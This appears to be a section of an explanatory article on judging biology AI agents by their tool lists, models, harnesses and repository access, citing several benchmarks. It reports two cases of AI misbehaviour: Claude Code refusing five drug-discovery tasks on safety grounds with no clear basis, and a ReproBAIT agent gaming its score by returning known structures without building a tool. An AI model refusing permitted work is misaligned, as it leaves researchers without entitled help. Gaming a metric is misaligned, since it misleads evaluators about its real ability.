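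The two curated systems in the comparison, SciToolAgent (more than 500 tools) and ChemCrow (specialized in chemistry), had no suitable tools for 23 of the fields. Both scored zero in these fields, while the agent with ToolRosella's tools scored 82.5%. Di and colleagues picked out these fields because the curated lists didn't cover them, so the zeros were expected, but they show that a list of 500 tools can leave out whole fields.

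A more informative experiment added ToolRosella's tools to three other agents without changing how those agents worked:

| Agent | Success without the added tools | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| RepoMaster | 16.3% | 81.5% |
| OpenAgents | 22.0% | 82.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1.3% | 77.9% |

Each agent improved by at least 60 percentage points when only its tools changed. This strongly supports the modest claim that more tools can give an agent new abilities.

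The experiment is also evidence for Leskovec's view that agents do better with prepared tools. RepoMaster is designed to find code projects and run them directly, so it could already reach much of this kind of software, but it still failed at most of the tasks. Access alone wasn't enough, and RepoMaster needed a person or program to install the software and give it a clear interface first.

The starting scores may also be unusually low. General coding agents scored about 80% on CompBioBench with almost no preparation, although the tasks were different. Stronger models or better instructions might have raised OpenClaw's starting score well above 1.3%, leaving much less room for the added tools to improve it.

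### The same tools with different models

There is good evidence that an agent's abilities come mainly from its model rather than from the number of packages available to it. In BixBench3, scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.48 even though every model had the same starting software and repositories.

Agents given the same curated tools also perform differently. *Can Coding Agents Tackle Early-Stage Drug Discovery?* (Akyürek, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 66 tasks, giving each the same few hundred functions from Biomni. On the 61 tasks that all three attempted, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 62%, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro 53%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 46%. Claude Code declined the other five for safety reasons, although the researchers found no clear basis for the refusals.

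Most of the wrong answers came from poor planning or reasoning. In one task, the agents had to find a protein linked to melanoma, a skin cancer, by ranking genes on their number of harmful variants. All three agents began with genes related to melanoma, but then counted variants linked to any disease. They chose genes such as BRCA2, which is much better known for its role in breast cancer, instead of the correct answer, CDKN2A.

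In another task, Codex had to predict how the body breaks down certain small molecules. It misread which molecules the question meant, ran the prediction on a zinc ion, and listed the ion in its final answer. A chemist would have seen at once that the result made no sense.

Akyürek and colleagues then took some of the tasks that all three agents had failed and gave the agents an expert's method, including which databases to use and in what order. The agents could now solve most of them. They already had the necessary tools but hadn't worked out how to combine them, so extra packages would have helped less than the instructions did.

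*BiomniBench*, a set of 100 data-analysis tasks from Phylo, points to the same weakness. Its graders assess the whole analysis, not just the answer. Agents were good at basing their claims on real sources, but they often chose poor methods or misinterpreted the biology. Changing the harness affected scores more than moving from one model generation to the next.

The best harness can depend on the model. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16 of 63 attempts in Claude Code and 13 in an open-source harness called PI. GPT-5.4 passed 6 in PI and 2 in Codex. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. LatchBio also found that open-source harnesses with fewer tools led to faster and cheaper runs, so a longer tool list may not be better.

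A model can also know the biology and still be unable to use the software. *Same Biology, Different Scores* describes an experiment with pairs of tasks that had the same scientific content, but only one task in each pair required the model to run code. Some models scored almost perfectly without code and close to zero with it. On tasks that mostly required reasoning, access to code sometimes made the results worse. These findings are preliminary because the experiment had only two such comparisons.

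A model's knowledge can sometimes replace a tool. In BioMysteryBench, human experts used algorithms or databases to identify features of a dataset, while Claude sometimes recognized the sequences or patterns directly. A list of tools or a count of packages would not reflect that ability.

### Rebuilding a missing tool

An agent that can't install a program may be able to write a replacement. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI tools for biology. Researchers at SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute asked coding agents without internet access to rebuild selected functions of three published tools. The agents had training data, a GPU, a time limit, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper that described the tool.

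The best agents matched the originals on the main measure for the two simpler tools, but none clearly succeeded with the most complex one. Results also varied between models, even though all had the same hardware, time and data.

A replacement that matches the original on one measure may still be worse in other ways, since the agents knew what to optimize and could neglect everything else. In the hardest task, one agent got high scores by returning known structures instead of building a working tool. Some models may also have memorized the published code during training. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of this, although they couldn't determine how much it affected the scores.

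ReproBAIT shows that closing the repositories doesn't remove every ability that depends on specialized software. An agent's abilities can therefore extend beyond both its reachable set and its advertised list. This weakens the case for measuring ability by package count, but it also makes the advertised list look even less complete.

The repositories still matter. Rebuilding a tool took hours of computing and suitable training data, while installing a package usually takes minutes. Most biology programs have far more functions than the few that Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested. An agent that had to rebuild each program in a long analysis would have many more chances to make a mistake.

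The effects of the model and the tools also depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to the repositories raises a weak model's success rate by 5 percentage points, from 5% to 10%, and a strong model's by 50, from 30% to 80%. The 80% success rate can't then be credited to the model or the catalog alone, because the strong model reaches only 30% without the repositories and the weak model reaches only 10% with them.

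If this is roughly how agents work, the same repositories will become more useful as models improve. An assessment of an agent could then go out of date when its developer switches to a new model, even if the tool list and network settings stay the same.

### What to record besides the tool list

Anyone who assesses what an agent can do in biology needs several facts that a tool list leaves out:

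| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model, its version and its reasoning setting | Models with the same software can get very different results |
| The harness and its instructions | The same model can do better in one harness than in another |
| The software already installed | The agent can use it immediately, even without network access |
| The permitted repositories and any limits on installation | They determine which packages the agent can add |
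| Other permitted websites | The agent may need them for databases, model weights or source code |
| Memory, disk space, GPUs and time limits | A package may install on a machine that can't run it |
| The test tasks and the number of attempts | One success may be luck, and one failure may be bad luck |

The date belongs in the record too, because the repositories add packages every day.

One setting can change what an agent can do. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Science, Claude's code can use an NVIDIA GPU on a Linux machine only after the user turns on a switch, and sessions already running at that point continue without the GPU. Two people with the same model and packages could therefore get different results from a protein-folding program.

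Memory can matter just as much. Phylo gives the example of a genome assembler that needs hundreds of gigabytes to piece together a genome from reads. Phylo also points out that pip and conda can't install every bioinformatics program, so an assessor should ask whether the agent can download source code or use programs that a company has set up on its own servers.

The most useful test would run the agent with the same permissions and hardware that its users will have. If the developer blocks the repositories during the test but opens them for users, the test may miss abilities that users can add with one command. A test can also overstate what the agent can do, for example when a company tests it with open internet access and then runs it on a restricted network.

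If a developer removes a tool from an agent's list to prevent misuse, the agent may still be able to install the same software from a repository. To block it, the developer would also have to restrict the agent's access to repositories or the network, and even then a capable model might write a partial replacement.

Tool lists are still useful because they show which tools the makers chose to support, and often which ones they tested. Huang and colleagues had to get each of Biomni's 150 tools to pass a test, but nobody has checked whether Biomni can use most of the packages in Bioconda. Users can reasonably expect the makers to fix a listed tool that stops working, but if an agent installs an obscure package and gets a strange result, the user may have to work out alone whether the package, the agent or the data is at fault. A hospital laboratory that runs the same analysis every week may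 care much more about support for the tools it uses than about access to thousands of other packages.
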